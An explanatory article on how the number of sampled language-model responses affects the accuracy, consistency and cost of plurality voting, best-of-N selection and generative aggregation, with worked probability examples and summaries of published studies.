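# How the number of sampled responses affects the quality and cost of combined language-model answers

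## Sampling several responses, combining them and counting the cost

Repeated sampling means asking a language model the same question several times and combining the responses into one answer. It is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers rather than during training. The method suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where one response may fail and another succeed. Extra responses always cost money but do not always improve the final answer. Much depends on how the system uses them.

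A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random, weighted by probability. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge after a few words and end at different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the most probable token, and at higher values it chooses less probable ones more often.

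A *candidate* is one complete response sampled from a model, and *N* is the number of candidates sampled for a question. The *aggregator* is the rule or model that combines several candidates into one answer, and *K* is the number of candidates it receives at a time. In the simplest systems, K equals N. K is smaller when a system first discards, groups or merges candidates (*pool reduction*), or when the aggregator reads only part of the pool at a time. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) keep a pool of 16 candidates and have the model read four per call, so the pool can contain more text than the model can read at once. N can also vary between questions. Under *adaptive stopping*, a system decides during sampling when to stop.

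### Three families of aggregator

Suppose a model is asked what an 80-dollar jacket costs after a shop raises the price by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. The right answer is 75 dollars, because the cut applies to 100 dollars, not 80. The five candidate answers below are invented, and the ratings in the last column are used only for best-of-N.

| Candidate | Working | Final answer | Rating |
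|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rise and a fall of 25% cancel out | 80 | 0.55 |
| B | 80 + 20 = 100; 25% of 100 is 25; 100 − 25 = 75 | 75 | 0.81 |
| C | 25% of 80 is 20; up 20, then down 20 | 80 | 0.74 |
| D | Equal percentages, so the price returns to its start | 80 | 0.60 |
| E | 80 + 20 = 100; 25% of 100 is 25; 100 − 25 = 85 | 85 | 0.66 |

A **plurality vote** returns the final answer that occurs most often, regardless of the working. Here 80 gets three votes and the other two answers get one each, so the vote returns 80, which is wrong. Researchers often call this method self-consistency or majority voting, although the winner does not need a majority. It works only where a program can tell that two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. As N grows, the vote settles on the *modal answer*, the one the model would give most often in infinitely many samples. Li, Zhang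 and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, point out that temperature affects both what the vote settles on and how quickly it settles. In their mathematics tests, votes at higher temperatures needed more samples to settle but reached higher accuracy, and the best temperature was often near 1.0.

**Best-of-N** returns the candidate that a *scorer* rates highest. The scorer may be a reward model (a model trained to predict quality), a verifier that checks correctness, or an ordinary language model acting as judge. With the ratings above, it picks B and returns 75. If the scorer had preferred C's tidy layout, it would have returned 80 from the same five candidates. Computer programs can be checked partly by running them. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, run each candidate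 program on a set of visible tests and, from those that pass, choose the one whose tokens have the highest average log-probability under the model.

In **generative aggregation**, a language model reads the question and K candidates and writes a new answer. It might keep the step that B and E share, taking 25% of 100, then redo the subtraction and return 75. It could do this even if B were missing, because E uses the right method and slips only at the end. A vote or best-of-N can only return an answer that some candidate contains. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the written answer was right on about 1% of questions where every candidate was wrong. More of the benefit seems to come from questions where a minority of the candidates are correct. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) compares writing a new answer from three candidates with choosing one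 of them, and writing had a larger advantage when only one of the three was correct than when two were. But if three of five candidates give 80, the model may simply return 80 too.

### Coverage, delivered accuracy and consistency

*Coverage* is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate among N. Many papers call it pass@k, and *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the two are the same when k is the number of responses sampled. *Delivered accuracy* is the share of questions on which the single returned answer is correct. On the jacket question, coverage is 1 because candidate B is right, but the vote's delivered accuracy is 0.

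Real models produce the same pattern. Zhang and Amini (2026), in *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling*, sampled 25 responses from each of two models on a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The right answer was 294. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, gave 294 5 times and 1225 6 times. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave 294 11 times and 810 13 times. A vote within either model returns a wrong answer, although coverage is 1 for both. Pooling all 50 responses puts 294 ahead with 16 votes, because the two models' most common wrong answers differ. The margins are one or two responses, so another 25 samples could reverse any of these rankings.

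Coverage depends only on the candidates, so when two aggregators are given the same candidates, any difference in accuracy comes from how well they use them. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares aggregators this way, with eight candidates per question. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 52.0% when asked to pick the best of its own candidates, while choosing the most common answer gave 69.3%. That was the widest of six gaps. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, the gap was 1.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 150 questions. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra coverage improves best-of-N accuracy only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

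*Consistency* is how often the whole procedure returns the same answer when it is rerun. Suppose the model answers the jacket question with 80 on 60% of attempts, 75 (the correct answer) on 25% and 85 on 15%. Two single responses then agree 44.5% of the time, while two separate votes over five responses each, with random tie-breaking, agree about 62% of the time. Voting makes the system more consistent but less accurate. A single response is right 25% of the time, and a five-way vote only about 17%. With several hundred responses, the vote would return 80 almost every time. If a user reruns such a system and gets the same number twice, the match suggests that the number is the model's most common answer, but it doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

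### What the responses cost

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). The ratio is five to one on the current top models, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation. Let P be the length of the prompt in tokens, R the average length of a response and W the length of whatever the aggregator writes, and let *a* and *b* be the input and output prices. Then, for an aggregator that works in a single call,

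cost = N × (P × a + R × b) + (P + K × R) × a + W × b

The first term is the cost of generating the candidates. The rest is the cost of the aggregator, which reads the question and K candidates and then writes its own output. If the aggregator makes several calls, its part of the cost is counted once per call, and if it is a different model, its own prices apply to that part.

A plurality vote adds almost nothing to the cost of sampling, because a short program can extract the final answers and count them. The other families of methods cost more. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, each response has 1,000, N = 8, and an output token costs as much as five input tokens. Measured in input tokens, one response costs 200 + 5,000 = 5,200, and eight cost 41,600. A judge that reads all eight and names the best adds about 8,200. A generative aggregator that reads all eight and writes another 1,000 tokens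 adds 13,200, for a total of 54,800. That total would more than pay for a vote over ten candidates, so comparing the two methods at eight candidates each makes generative aggregation look better than it would at equal cost. Passing only four of the eight responses to the aggregator would save 4,000, or about 7% of the total, so in this example the cost depends far more on N than on K.

Mirzaei found that best-of-N with the model as its own judge used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, because the judging step processed eight full solutions again. Voting used only 0.22 to 0.37. Papers that count only output tokens miss this difference, while those that add input and output tokens together overstate it in money terms, since input tokens are cheaper. The aggregator also does not always receive everything the model wrote. Gemini 3 Flash does not expose its full reasoning, so Venkatraman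 and colleagues gave the aggregator the summaries that Google's interface provides.

All N requests begin with the same prompt, so a provider can use prompt caching to avoid processing it N times. While reading a prompt, a model computes intermediate results, called key-value states, that it uses to write the response. Prompt caching stores these states and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt and, on most recent models, a tenth of the normal price for each reuse. Processing the prompt for ten requests then costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of one prompt instead of 10 times.

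Caching reduces only the cost of the prompt, so the saving depends on the task. Ten responses of 1,000 tokens about a 20,000-token document would cost 250,000 in the units above without caching and 93,000 with it. Caching saves nothing on a short mathematics problem, because providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and 512 on Anthropic's newest. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guidance, a stored prompt becomes available only after the first response has started, so ten requests sent at the same instant cannot use it. Sending one request and waiting for its response to begin allows the other nine to use the stored prompt.

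Waiting time grows much more slowly than cost as the number of responses rises, if the system samples them in parallel. To produce one token, a graphics processor must fetch all the model's weights from memory, and for a single response this takes longer than the arithmetic. If the processor works on eight responses together, it fetches the weights once for all eight. Galanti and colleagues model the time for one step as the larger of the fetching time and the computing time. They estimate that an Nvidia A100 can handle about 153 responses at once, and an H100 about 295, before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, with weights stored in 16 bits. The estimate leaves out some memory traffic that grows with the length of the text. It also assumes that the processor has no other work, but 100 users with eight responses each already make 800 responses.

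Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, running on one processor, generated sixteen parallel responses in less than twice the time it took to generate one of the same length. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) likewise describes decoding time as nearly constant over a considerable range. In practice, responses differ in length and a vote cannot finish until the slowest one is complete, so the wait still increases slowly with N. Generative aggregation adds another stage, which cannot begin until the responses are ready. Parallel generation does not lower a bill based on tokens, so eight responses still cost about eight times as much as one.

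### Reading a cost-quality curve

A cost-quality curve plots accuracy against N, tokens or dollars, and the choice among these three can change which method looks better. For example, the generative aggregator uses eight candidates but costs as much as ten and a half, so it looks better when plotted against N than against cost. It also matters whether the vertical axis shows coverage or delivered accuracy, because adding candidates can lower delivered accuracy but never coverage. A steep coverage curve is therefore easily mistaken for evidence that the product is improving.

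The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are evenly spaced. A straight rising line on such an axis means that each doubling of the number of candidates adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 8 to 16 candidates then adds only as many points as going from 1 to 2, but requires eight times as many extra candidates.

Researchers seldom run a separate experiment for each number of responses. Mirzaei generated 16 responses per question and drew random subsets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 from them, 200 times at each size, recording whether each subset's vote was right and how many tokens its responses contained. For the 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, accuracy rises from 55.7% at 550 tokens to 69.3% at 8,803. A rival method justifies its token use if its accuracy is above this curve at the same token count. Resampling is sound and saves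 computation, but it makes curves look more certain than they are, because neighbouring points share most of their responses and all 200 draws of size 16 are identical. Larger pools help. Galanti and colleagues generate 50 responses per task and calculate the exact average over all subsets of each size.

Having too few questions is often the larger problem. Many of the curves come from a single year's AIME, which has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. Single-response accuracy had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on small sets such as AIME. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also questions single-run comparisons on AIME 2025.

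In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. For one run, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. A system that solves 15 of 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 68%.

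Comparing two settings on the same questions is more precise than this, because a hard problem is hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if each model answers once and the analysis ignores that both answered the same tasks. Pairing the questions and averaging over many runs lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points. If AIME problems behaved like those tasks, the threshold for 30 problems would be roughly 5 to 9 points, which is more than the gain from 8 to 16 candidates on many published curves.

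## What probability theory predicts as responses are added

Measured curves are noisy, so it helps to know what shape to expect. Elementary probability predicts the shape for votes and for best-of-N if the responses to a question are independent, meaning that the model gives each answer with a fixed probability and no response influences another. Generative aggregation has no comparable formula because the aggregator can write an answer that no candidate contains.

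Treating responses as independent is a good approximation when one model answers repeatedly at fixed settings. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, examined recorded answers from a small Llama model that attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Apart from sampling noise, the success rate on a problem barely changed between sessions. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, notes that independence can fail if a provider reuses hidden state between calls, one call feeds into the next, or two responses draw on related random numbers.

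Independent responses can still share a mistake. If a model misreads a question 70% of the time, most of its responses will contain the misreading, even though no response influenced another.

### Votes between two answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each response is right with probability p. Three responses produce a correct majority if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.8 this comes to 89.6%, and for p = 0.45 to 42.5%, so two extra responses help on one question and hurt on the other. For any odd N,

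accuracy = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), with k running from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N responses are right.

The pattern is easier to see by adding two responses at a time. Two new votes can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other side. Subtracting the cases in which this turns a right result wrong from those in which it turns a wrong result right gives

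change in accuracy from N to N + 2 = C(N, M) × [p(1 − p)]^M × (2p − 1), where M = (N + 1)/2

Every factor except 2p − 1 is positive, so each extra pair of votes raises accuracy towards 100% if p is above one half and lowers it towards zero if p is below one half. With random tie-breaking, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it, so on a two-answer question a fourth response adds cost without improving accuracy.

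Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) used this model in *Reasoning in Token Economies* to explain why self-consistency works. They pointed out that the vote settles quickly when p is near 0 or 1 but slowly when p is near one half. At p = 0.8, nine votes give 98% accuracy. At p = 0.55, 101 votes give only 84%.

### Votes among many answers

Most questions allow many wrong answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split. Suppose a model is right on 40% of attempts. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, a large vote will choose that answer. If they divide equally among six wrong answers, each gets 10%, and about 30 votes are enough for the correct answer to win 95% of the time.

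As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability with which the model gives it, so the modal answer wins. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a short proof. Let Δ be the margin, meaning the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. Take any one rival and score each response +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then limits the probability that the rival catches up to exp(−NΔ²/2). Adding this up over all rivals, with m possible answers in total, shows that the vote returns the modal answer with probability at least

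1 − (m − 1) × exp(−NΔ²/2)

The proof holds whether or not the modal answer is correct. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove a sharper bound for both cases. As N grows, the probability of an error shrinks exponentially if the modal answer is correct, and the probability of returning the correct answer shrinks exponentially if the modal answer is wrong.

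Voting accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct. For the small Llama model, Bay and Yearick put that share at 45%, although the model had more than a 50% chance of answering correctly on only 20% of the questions. The correct answer often won without a majority because the wrong responses were split among different answers.

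This also means that a record of which responses were right is not enough to predict the result of a vote. In the example above, both versions of the question have 40% correct responses, but the votes converge to opposite results. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) derives the tightest possible bounds on voting accuracy for records that contain only correctness labels. If the record also includes how many responses gave each answer, the paper's method computes the exact average voting accuracy over all subsets of a given size, without drawing random subsets. For a model whose answer probabilities are known, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives the corresponding formula, which adds up the probabilities of all vote counts in which the correct answer leads.

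If the program that counts votes treats "75" and "75.00" as different answers, a correct answer given in 40% of the responses could be split into 25% and 15%, and lose to a wrong answer with 30%. The proof assumes that all the responses come from the same distribution. A system that mixes several models has a different distribution for each, and it may learn to weight their votes differently.

### How many votes are enough

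The number of votes needed depends mainly on the margin. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two leading answers. After N responses, the difference between their counts has mean NΔ and standard deviation √(N(p₁ + p₂ − Δ²)). For large N this difference roughly follows a normal distribution, so it is positive with 95% probability when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Solving for N gives

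N ≈ 2.71 × (p₁ + p₂ − Δ²) / Δ²

Because Δ² is in the denominator, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The table compares this estimate with the two bounds above, all for 95% reliability with one serious rival answer.

| Two leading shares | Margin | Normal estimate | Li and Long's bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 38 | 86 | 150 |
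| 0.40 and 0.35 | 0.05 | 809 | 1,794 | 2,397 |

The bounds are larger because they hold for every N without approximation. The normal estimate, about 40 votes in the first case and about 800 in the second, is more useful for planning. It accounts for only the top two answers, so a question with several close rivals needs more votes.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that no tighter proof could remove the dependence on 1/Δ² in the worst case. For any margin Δ, they construct a question on which a vote with fewer than about 1/Δ² responses fails with a probability that does not shrink as the margin does. The number of responses needed depends on the size of the two shares as well as the margin. Shares of 0.20 and 0.15 also differ by 0.05, but they need only about 375 responses, because fewer responses go to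 either answer and the difference between their counts fluctuates less.

Bay and Yearick suggest a different rule of thumb, that a vote settles after roughly as many responses as there are "effective answers". They define this number as 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. When the top two answers have shares of 0.40 and 0.35 and the rest is spread thinly, it is about 3.5, far below the 800 votes such a question needs. The rule may work better for a benchmark average, where a few close questions make little difference, than for a single question.

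A user normally knows only the observed shares, not the true ones. Li and colleagues propose treating the leading answer as the modal one, with about 95% confidence, if its observed share exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.16/√N. The required gap is 0.18 at N = 40 and 0.12 at N = 100. Their derivation treats the two counts as independent, although a response that votes for one answer can't vote for the other. When two answers receive nearly all the votes, the correct threshold is closer to 1.64/√N, or 0.26 at N = 40. Either threshold applies to one check at a fixed N, not to repeated checks during sampling.

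The margin also explains Li and colleagues' finding that the best temperature for voting is lower when there are fewer responses. Lower temperatures concentrate the responses on fewer answers, which usually widens the margin, so a few responses can be enough to identify the modal answer. With more responses, voting can still identify it despite the smaller margins that come with higher temperatures.

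### Why a benchmark curve can rise and then fall

Suppose each response is right with probability 0.8 on half of a benchmark's questions. On the other half, each is right with probability 0.45, and all the wrong responses to a question give the same answer. The two-answer formula gives the following percentages. The last column shows how often two separate runs of the whole vote return the same answer.

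| N | Accuracy, first half | Accuracy, second half | Accuracy, all questions | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 42.5 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| 9 | 98.0 | 37.9 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| 21 | 99.9 | 32.1 | 66.0 | 78.1 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 15.6 | 57.8 | 86.8 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy peaks at nine votes, returns to the level of a single response at about 45, and then falls towards 50%. The gains come early because 0.8 is far from 0.5, while the losses build slowly because 0.45 is close to it. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 9.6 points on the first half of the questions and lowers it by 2.5 points on the second. Going from nine to eleven raises it by 0.8 points on the first half and lowers it by 1.2 points on the second.

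Consistency, in contrast, keeps rising as N grows, as it did on the jacket question. The probability that two runs agree is the sum, over all answers, of the squared probability that the vote returns that answer. On both halves of the benchmark, this sum approaches 1 as N grows. A team that increases N until its system gives stable answers could therefore pass the accuracy peak without noticing.

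Real benchmarks contain questions of varying difficulty, which smooths the accuracy curve. Wang and colleagues modelled this variation with the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. They found that as responses are added, average accuracy converges to a value between 0 and 1, even though accuracy on each question converges to 0 or 1.

Models with the same average single-response accuracy can benefit differently from voting. On two-answer questions, a model that is right with probability 0.6 on every question improves from 60% towards 100% as votes are added, while a model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest stays at 60%. Liu shows that two responses per question, with known correct answers, are enough to distinguish these cases. On two-answer tasks, three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with exactly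 one correct response are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

In the benchmark above, 40.8% of pairs would have exactly one correct response and 17.1% would have none, so the test would predict a gain. Liu's formulas would put the accuracy of three votes between 64.3% and 69.6% (the true value is 66.1%), but they would put the limit for infinitely many votes between 34% and 100%. A small trial can therefore support a decision about three votes but not about hundreds. In tests on two language tasks, each with two possible answers, Liu used the method to establish gains of more than half a percentage point in some settings. Liu also observed one model overtake another after voting, despite having lower single-response accuracy.

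### An early test on GPT-3.5

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found real data in which the curves rose and then fell, and explained them by this mixture of difficulties. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, a model now several generations old, but it is still the fullest worked example of the theory.

The study covers two designs, Vote and Filter-Vote. Vote is a plurality vote over all N candidate answers. In Filter-Vote, the model writes an explanation with each answer, and a language model then judges each candidate separately as correct or incorrect. Only the accepted candidates vote, unless the filter rejects all N, in which case they all vote. The number of voting candidates, K, is therefore smaller than N when the filter rejects some candidates but not all.

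Chen and colleagues call a question easy if the system would answer it correctly with infinitely many calls, and hard otherwise. For Vote, a question is hard when some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. Filter-Vote compares only the accepted candidates, so each answer's share is multiplied by the rate at which the filter accepts it. Suppose the correct answer has a share of 0.35 and a wrong one has 0.50. If the filter accepts 80% of the correct candidates and 50% of the wrong ones, the products are 0.28 and 0.25, and the hard question becomes easy. A filter that accepts the wrong answer at a higher rate than the correct one can make an easy question hard.

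For the mathematics, they took a benchmark of two-answer questions in which a fraction α are easy, with success probability p₁, and the rest are hard, with success probability p₂. The change in accuracy from N to N + 2 votes then has the same sign as

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^M, where M = (N + 1)/2

If p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, the easy questions are further from one half than the hard ones, so their gains run out first. Accuracy then rises and later falls, or falls from the start if there are too few easy questions. If p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, the losses on hard questions run out first, and accuracy either rises throughout or falls and then rises. The paper's theorem matches some of these conditions to the wrong shapes, but the formula in its proof and the paper's simulations both give the shapes described here. For example, with success probabilities of 0.85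 and 0.4, the simulated curve rises and then falls, and with 0.65 and 0.1 it falls and then rises.

Suppose each response has a 0.85 chance of being correct on easy questions and a 0.1 chance on hard ones. As responses are added, accuracy rises steadily on a benchmark with 60% easy questions. On one with 40% easy questions, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, according to the formula, and then recovers.

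Setting the change to zero gives the best number of votes, up to rounding:

N* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the benchmark in the previous table this is 8.2, and the nearest odd number, nine, is indeed the peak.

The real tests used four sets of multiple-choice questions: high-school physics from MMLU, TruthfulQA, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and the fact-checking set AVeriTeC. Chen and colleagues averaged each result over 1,000 runs. On the physics questions, Vote improved and then declined as the number of calls grew, while Filter-Vote declined and then improved. The researchers classed 53% of these questions as easy and 47% as hard for Vote, and 56% and 44% for Filter-Vote. Within each class, the curves moved in the predicted directions. Easy questions are by definition the ones Vote answers correctly in the limit, so its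 accuracy approaches 53% as calls are added.

On AVeriTeC, GPT-3.5 chose one of four verdicts for each of 500 claims. The accuracy of both designs rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67% of the time on one easy claim. On one hard claim, it was correct 34% of the time but gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote almost always returned that wrong verdict.

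With more than two answers or with a filter, the two-answer formula no longer applies, so they fitted an approximate one. On an easy question, the error rate after N calls is

exp(−c₁N − c₂√N + c₃)

and on a hard question the same expression gives the accuracy. Each question has its own three constants, and the predicted benchmark curve is the average over questions. They fitted the constants on AVeriTeC using results at 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 calls. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy at 100 randomly drawn numbers of calls.

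The predicted best number of calls also matched the observed one exactly in every setting Chen and colleagues tried, but only on synthetic questions, which satisfy the formula's assumptions by construction. The match therefore confirms the algebra but is little evidence about real tasks. Fitting the model also requires questions with known answers and up to 100 calls on each, and a team with that data can already read most of the curve directly. Chen and colleagues left the cost of the calls to future work.

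Wrong answers still outvote correct ones in newer models. Li and Long sampled nine responses to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In most of these cases the correct answer never appeared. It appeared but lost on only 6.6% of all problems for each model. More votes can noticeably lower accuracy only on problems where the correct answer appears but loses, so across problems of mixed difficulty, accuracy may level off more often than it clearly falls. Li and Long capped each response at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some correct solutions.

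Choosing N from the highest point of a measured curve can also make performance look better than it is, because the highest point is partly luck. Li and Long repeatedly picked the best of several configurations on 150 questions and checked the choice on the remaining ones. The error rate on the remaining questions should exceed a 95% upper confidence limit in about 5% of trials. It did so in 8.7% and 8.1% of trials when the choice was among four or five vote counts, and in 22.5% when it was among 25 configurations that also varied the prompt and the temperature. Their corrected limit held in every trial but was much looser. For GPT-4.1 mini on grade-school mathematics, the corrected limit was 10.9%, while the error rate on the remaining questions was 3.9%.

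### Choosing a correct candidate with a verifier

A perfect scorer needs far fewer responses than a vote because only one candidate has to be correct. If each response is right with probability p, at least one of N is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the correct answer has probability 0.40 and its rival 0.35, a perfect scorer reaches 95% reliability with six responses, while a vote needs about 800.

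Huang and colleagues show that the number of responses needed is proportional to 1/Δ for best-of-N and 1/Δ² for voting, where Δ is the margin. Their result applies when the correct answer is the model's most probable answer and the scorer ranks it above every other answer. They justify the second condition by noting that the model's own answer probabilities would serve as such a scorer. But a system has to estimate those probabilities, and doing so by counting responses is the same task as voting.

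*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that best-of-N benefits from any change that makes a correct answer more likely to appear at least once. Voting benefits only if the change brings the correct answer closer to being the most common one. More varied prompts can therefore help best-of-N but hurt voting on the same question.

Most real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier passes correct candidates at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, and the system returns a random candidate from those that pass. A fraction pt of all candidates are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. As N grows, accuracy on the question settles at

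pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then 9% of all candidates are correct and pass, and another 9% are wrong and pass, so accuracy levels off at 50%. The table shows how accuracy changes as candidates are added, assuming the system returns a random candidate when none passes.

| N | Coverage (%) | Delivered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 27.9 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 40.0 |
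| 16 | 81.5 | 48.0 |
| 32 | 96.6 | 49.9 |
| Limit | 100 | 50 |

The verifier still raises accuracy from 10% to 48% with 16 responses. Doubling to 32 adds less than two points, although coverage rises by 15. After that, only a better verifier helps, and reducing false passes helps more than reducing false rejections. Accepting every correct candidate (t = 1) would raise the limit only to 53%, while reducing f from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise it to 91%.

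A vote among the candidates that pass can do better than a random choice. In the same example, half of the passing candidates are correct. If the wrong ones give several different answers, the correct answer gets the most votes, and a large vote returns it almost every time. Filter-Vote works this way. The calculation assumes that the verifier passes every wrong answer at the same rate, which is optimistic because a common, plausible mistake may also be more likely to pass.

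The formula also has to use the rates for each individual question, not averages over a benchmark, because two verifiers with the same average error rates can have very different limits. Suppose every question has p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, but all wrong candidates pass on a tenth of the questions and none pass on the rest. The average value of f is still 0.1, but the limit is 9% on that tenth and 100% on the rest, or 91% overall instead of 50%. Software tests might behave like this, since a test suite that misses a bug once misses it every time.

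### Choosing the best candidate by a graded score

For an essay or a summary, quality is a matter of degree. Suppose the quality of the candidates for one prompt follows a normal distribution, and measure it in standard deviations above the average candidate. A perfect scorer returns the best of N draws, and the expected value of the best is

m(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The expression follows from the fact that any of the N draws can be the highest, and the other N − 1 must then lie below it.

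| N | Perfect scorer, m(N) | Scorer with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.74 standard deviations with 12 extra responses, but adding the same amount again takes 84 more responses, for a total of 100.

If score and true quality are jointly normal, an imperfect scorer multiplies the expected gain at every N by r, the correlation between the two. With both in standard units, quality equals r times the score plus an error that is unrelated to the score and averages zero. The highest of N scores has an expected value of m(N), and the error still averages zero, so the expected quality of the selected response is r × m(N). With r = 0.5, the system gets half of the possible gain, so 100 candidates give an expected quality of 1.25, slightly less than a perfect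 scorer gets from six. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 at 16 candidates would achieve about as much as going from 16 to 100 candidates with the original scorer.

If r is zero, extra candidates don't improve the result, and if r is negative, they make it worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a weak verifier can pick a confidently wrong answer from a larger set.

The correlation has to hold among candidates for the same prompt. A scorer can show a high correlation across a benchmark because it gives high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones. That doesn't help distinguish between two answers to the same question, so the benchmark-wide correlation can greatly overstate the gain from best-of-N.

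The least realistic assumption is that r stays the same at the top of the score range. As N grows, the system relies more on extreme scores, which may reflect flaws in the scorer instead of unusually good answers. The formula predicts that quality never falls as N grows if r is positive, but quality can fall when a system over-optimises a reward model.

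## Records of thousands of responses per problem

The formulas above assume that each answer's probability is known. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by asking a model the same question hundreds or thousands of times and saving every response. If they publish these records, anyone can work out what a smaller number of responses would have achieved, without running the model again.

For coverage, the calculation is exact. If the log contains n responses to a problem and c of them are correct, the share of subsets of size N with at least one correct response is

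1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

A benchmark's coverage at N is the probability that a random subset of N responses to a problem includes at least one correct response, averaged over all problems. If 5 of a problem's 10,000 responses are correct, a random subset of 1,000 misses each of the five with probability 0.9 and misses all of them with probability about 0.59, so coverage on this problem is about 41% at N = 1,000.

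Researchers usually hold votes on random subsets of the saved responses, so the log must include each response's final answer. The evaluation in *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses 128 saved responses per problem and holds 500 votes at each subset size.

### The first large log

The best-known record comes from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who sampled 10,000 responses per problem from two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The problems covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and competitive programming. They also used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to make 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues from GitHub.

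Coverage kept rising with more responses in almost every test. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 responses. The exception was the Pythia family on competitive programming, where none of its models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

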